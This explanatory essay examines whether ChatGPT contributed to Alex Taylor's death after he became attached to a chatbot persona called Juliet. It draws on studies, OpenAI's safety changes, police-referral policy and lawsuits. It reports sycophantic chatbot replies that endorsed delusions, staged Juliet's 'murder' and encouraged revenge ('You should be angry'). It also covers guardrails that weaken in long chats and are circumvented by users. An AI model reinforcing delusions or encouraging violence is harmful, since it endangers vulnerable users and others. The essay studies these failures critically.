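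Some psychiatrists doubt that "AI psychosis" is a distinct condition. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", because the shorter term implies that the AI is the cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, uses his term but adds that it isn't an established diagnosis and that current evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. After reading the news, John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says that emergency departments and clinics were seeing something very different from what the press described.

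Clinicians at Vanderbilt, on the other hand, began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. The two impressions are compatible, because 28 cases in about 40 months at a large medical centre is less than one a month, which is enough for a few clinicians to notice but far too few to be a wave. The dispute over the name also matters less in Taylor's case, because he already had two established diagnoses and a chatbot can make an ordinary illness worse without creating a new one.

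### Whether a better chatbot would have replied differently

The third premise has the best evidence, though an early study seems to count against it. The Stanford-led study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), gave several models two test messages for each of five psychiatric symptoms, along with instructions based on clinical guidelines. GPT-4o responded appropriately to the delusional messages only about 45% of the time, and larger models did no better overall. When a user claimed to be dead, none of the models said that the user was alive. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time across all the symptoms.

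This small test included only two messages about delusions and nothing like a two-week relationship with a persona. Still, it supports one defence of OpenAI, that no chatbot available in April 2025 would have done much better.

For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave current and older models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 harmed users and had each model write the next reply. Another model then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The behaviours classed as delusional included endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient.

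| Replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

The second row is the fair comparison. The researchers picked these conversations because the original replies were bad, so even GPT-4o scored much better when rerun. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was more than two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's in that rerun. GPT-4 Turbo also did better than GPT-4o and is the older model, so OpenAI already had a model that was less likely to feed delusions when Taylor met Juliet.

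GPT-4 Turbo wasn't safer in every way. It discouraged self-harm or violence in 13.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the originals and 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer models aren't always safer either. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of replies. In longer conversations, with 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

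*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports how clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to 79 psychotic and 79 ordinary prompts without knowing which version had written them. The free version was about 26 times as likely to reply inappropriately to the psychotic prompts as to the ordinary ones. The risk was somewhat lower with GPT-5.

Taylor tried to get around ChatGPT's guardrails, and a determined user can get bad replies even from a good model. This leaves some doubt about how far the chatbot contributed to his death, but a better one would probably have given him fewer bad replies.

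### Whether different replies would have saved him

The fourth premise is the weakest. Only one of ChatGPT's replies is known to have followed ordinary safety advice. It reportedly gave Taylor crisis resources just before the police arrived, and they did not stop him. This was very late, but earlier advice of the same kind might also have failed. In their chat-log study, Moore and colleagues note that many participants went through repeated crises, and suggest that crisis line numbers may not work for everyone.

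Arguing with Alex Taylor might not have worked either. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and Alex punched his father, Kent, when Kent dismissed the chatbot as an echo box.

ChatGPT would have had a better chance of preventing Taylor's death if it had refused to play Juliet at all in early April. Without her, Taylor would have had no supposed murder to avenge. But he was also using Claude and DeepSeek, and he might have created her there. Taking Juliet away once he loved her would have been riskier. Users' fear that a company would erase "their" chatbot recurs throughout the logs that Moore and colleagues read, and it appeared to fuel delusions about AI developers. If OpenAI had shut Juliet down, Taylor would have had a real event to support his belief that the company had killed her.

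The quarrel at home was about AI, and it might not have happened that day if Taylor had not been so absorbed in Juliet, so it isn't really a rival explanation to the chatbot. The police response is more independent of the chatbot. Officers who had arrived with a crisis team and more time might have saved him whatever ChatGPT had written. This doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a death can have several, but better replies were only one of the ways the death might have been prevented.

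The coverage also pays too little attention to which replies mattered. The worst published ones encouraged revenge on OpenAI, but Taylor didn't attack anyone there. He made the police shoot him, which no published reply encouraged, and he wrote that he was doing it because he couldn't live without Juliet. The scene in which she died is therefore more likely to have contributed to his death than the replies about wanting blood, even though it fits the definition of sycophancy poorly and they fit it well.

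## What OpenAI said and changed after the reporting

OpenAI first responded publicly to cases like Taylor's with a two-sentence statement to reporters. Over the next sixteen months, it introduced new models, new tests and rules about calling the police. Its main posts on mental health don't mention Taylor. The changes to how ChatGPT responds to delusions and emotional attachment would have had the best chance of helping him, because they could have affected his conversations while he was getting to know Juliet. Even with these changes, ChatGPT would probably have offered him little on his last day beyond the crisis resources he reportedly got.

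### The statement to Rolling Stone

OpenAI acknowledged to Rolling Stone that ChatGPT can feel "more responsive and personal than prior technologies", especially to vulnerable people, and that this raises the stakes. It said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior".

OpenAI thereby concedes that the chatbot may make a vulnerable person worse, but the word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user. This fits Taylor's diagnoses, but not the story of Juliet's murder. The statement contains no finding about Taylor, and OpenAI didn't say whether it had looked at his account, which model he used or whether its systems had detected his threats.

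In *OpenAI Is Giving Exactly the Same Copy-Pasted Response Every Time*, Futurism's Frank Landymore compared six versions of the statement, which OpenAI had given to The New York Times, Rolling Stone, Vox, The Wall Street Journal and, twice, Futurism. The cases ranged from one involving obsessive-compulsive disorder to one involving a man who believed he could bend time, but the wording barely changed, except that only four of the six versions included the word "better". Landymore asked whether these tragedies weren't serious enough to deserve individual responses.

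A reply that fits every case isn't evidence that OpenAI had learned anything from this one, though press offices often reuse statements, and a company has privacy and legal reasons not to discuss a dead customer. Landymore did report one concrete step. OpenAI told Futurism that it had hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist with a background in forensic psychiatry, which deals with mental illness and the law, to help research ChatGPT's effects on users.

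### August and September 2025

On August 4, OpenAI went further in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), admitting that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such instances rare. Taylor appears to have experienced both delusion and emotional dependency.

The same day, ChatGPT began showing a pop-up in long sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break, with "Keep chatting" as one of its two buttons. Landymore, in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*, called this a "bare minimum intervention" and compared it to the "gamble responsibly" line in betting advertisements. That seems right for Taylor's case. As OpenAI described it, the pop-up responds to the length of a session, so Taylor would have seen the same message while mourning as someone who had spent a long evening on homework.

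On August 26, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its guardrails can weaken in long conversations. The company said ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. Classifiers, the automated filters that block harmful content, also sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

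Either fault could help explain why ChatGPT told Taylor he should want blood. But unless he had opened a new chat, his last exchange doesn't fit the pattern of safeguards weakening as a chat goes on, because ChatGPT gave him crisis resources at the end.

The August 26 post also described a gap closer to the Juliet conversations. OpenAI had concentrated on acute self-harm, and ChatGPT could miss other kinds of distress. In the company's example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-5 that would ground the person in reality, in this case by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest.

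With Taylor, grounding would have meant telling him that a computer model was generating Juliet's words and that nobody had died. This would have been most likely to work in early April, as would refusing to play Juliet.

Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), a commentary from the same day, welcomed the change of tone but doubted the company's sincerity, citing a history of putting profit before safety. The headline overstates the admission, because OpenAI had conceded only that ChatGPT missed warning signs and could reinforce a dangerous belief, not that it causes illness.

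In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company was testing this by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

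Routing might well have stopped the replies about blood, since a message about killing someone is an obvious one to send to a more careful model. It could also have backfired, because Taylor was searching ChatGPT for traces of Juliet and suspected OpenAI of taunting him. If her voice had vanished for one message and returned for the next, he could have taken that as proof.

### The October 2025 figures

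OpenAI released its update to GPT-5 on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On October 27, it published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with estimates of how many users were in trouble.

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted 0.07% and 0.15% to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Taylor might have belonged to all three groups in his last weeks.

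OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot. It published no error rates, but a made-up example shows why the 0.07% is a rough figure. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags 90% of them along with one in a thousand of all other users. It would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so counting the flags would give more than twice the true rate.

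In the tests, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new GPT-5 with earlier models. Automated graders scored the new model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, previous GPT-5 (automated) | Same, new GPT-5 (automated) |
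|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' column is more useful for judging Taylor's case because its baseline is GPT-4o. It also shows a smaller improvement. Undesired replies fell by 39%, which leaves about three-fifths of them in place, at least in conversations chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ over what a good reply is.

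The automated scores rose much more, but OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly measures how well the model learned the company's own rules. *ChatGPT*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, similarly warned that internal definitions and controlled tests could paint "a rosier picture" than daily use. OpenAI had pointed out that its test conversations were deliberately hard and that failure rates in them don't represent ordinary traffic. That addresses the concern that the tests were too easy, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a good answer.

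OpenAI also published sample replies. In one, a user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him that no aircraft can do that, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact. A similar reply to Taylor would have acknowledged his grief without agreeing that there had been a murder. In another sample, a user prefers talking to AI to talking to people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them. Such a reply could have addressed Taylor's romance with Juliet before he began mourning her.

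But both sample users write sincerely from the start, whereas a model might have taken Taylor's early messages for fiction or philosophy.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 replaced it as the default, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time and preferred its warmth. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the removal and adds that developers could still use the model in their own software.

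OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models had improved in personality and creative work. It didn't mention delusions or the April 2025 rollback. Users could also adjust the newer models' warmth and enthusiasm, which were part of what people had liked about GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which was probably the model Taylor used. The company wrote that losing it would "feel frustrating for some users". Taylor went through something worse than frustration when he believed OpenAI had taken Juliet from him.

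### Tests and safeguards in 2026

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside audit from April 2026, found that in the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic, escalated less and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the two models, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. The results differed greatly when the researchers used the same models through the API, the connection that developers use, so tests run only that way may not reflect what a user like Taylor would see.

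OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that is apparent only across several messages or chats. It describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern.

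Of OpenAI's measures, safety summaries are the most relevant to Taylor's threats. He asked ChatGPT for information about OpenAI's executives, a request that looks harmless without the context that he wanted revenge on them. A safety summary could have given ChatGPT that context even if he had made the request in a new chat.

OpenAI reported that safe replies in harm-to-others cases improved by 52% across several conversations, but by only 16% within a single long one. For suicide and self-harm, the gains were 39% across several conversations and 50% within a single long one. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work also covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so there might have been no summary of the two weeks in which Taylor fell in love with Juliet.

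The largest outside test came in August 2026 from Transluce, a research organisation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes handle creative writing and role-play about suicide poorly. Taylor was in obvious crisis only towards the end, and his earlier conversations seem to have been much closer to role-play.

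OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, presents an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. It covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies because, according to OpenAI, most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI now runs it on new models together with a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the October safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, includes both. A simulated user who pushes back represents Taylor better than a single prompt does, since he worked at getting around the guardrails.

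### Threats against other people

OpenAI's August 2025 post also described how the company handled users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone. Its systems passed such conversations to a small team, which could ban the account and could tell the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It is unknown whether this process was in place in April 2025 or whether anyone at OpenAI read Taylor's messages about killing Altman.

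A mass shooting in Canada showed how high OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police had been. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police alleged that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time. She added that the company had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account to the police if it found it now. OpenAI had also discovered that the suspect had used ChatGPT through a second account despite the ban.

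OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, sets out the newer procedure:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For the most serious cases, a deeper investigation rates the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts if the case is difficult.
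4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. The user need not have stated a target, a method or a time.

Taylor had named his target, so he would have a good chance of reaching the third step today. It is less certain that reviewers would call the risk imminent, because he was in Florida and no published message shows him preparing to travel to San Francisco.

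A referral might not have saved him either. A report about a man threatening murder could have made police respond more forcefully, though a warning several days earlier could have given the department time to arrange a calmer visit.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that it didn't say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. One case OpenAI cited was the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer, who denies the charge, objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI had done the same with Taylor's conversations, police would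 have seen his threats but not ChatGPT's reply, "You should be angry."

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI announced its newest measure on October 30. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. The company said the rollout would begin within weeks and promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

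This could have cut off the exchange about blood. It would also have closed the chat where Taylor was looking for Juliet, without giving him a reason to think he was wrong about who harmed her.

None of these rules would have changed much on April 25. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It's unclear whether that rule would have covered Taylor's plan to make officers shoot him, which endangered them as well as him, but his father had already called 911. In February and April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon add a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. Taylor would have had to set it up while he was well, but if he had chosen his father, an alert in mid-April might have prompted a conversation about his medication.

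### Lawsuits

By February 2026 a court had coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to handle the cases with care and respect, and asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The post names no plaintiffs, so it doesn't show whether Taylor's family is among them.

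Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. The suit also alleges that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI's request for patience is reasonable for these claims, which are still allegations. It is less persuasive as a reason for saying nothing about Taylor, because OpenAI is better placed than anyone to provide much of what remains unknown about his case, such as which model he used and whether anyone reviewed his threats.
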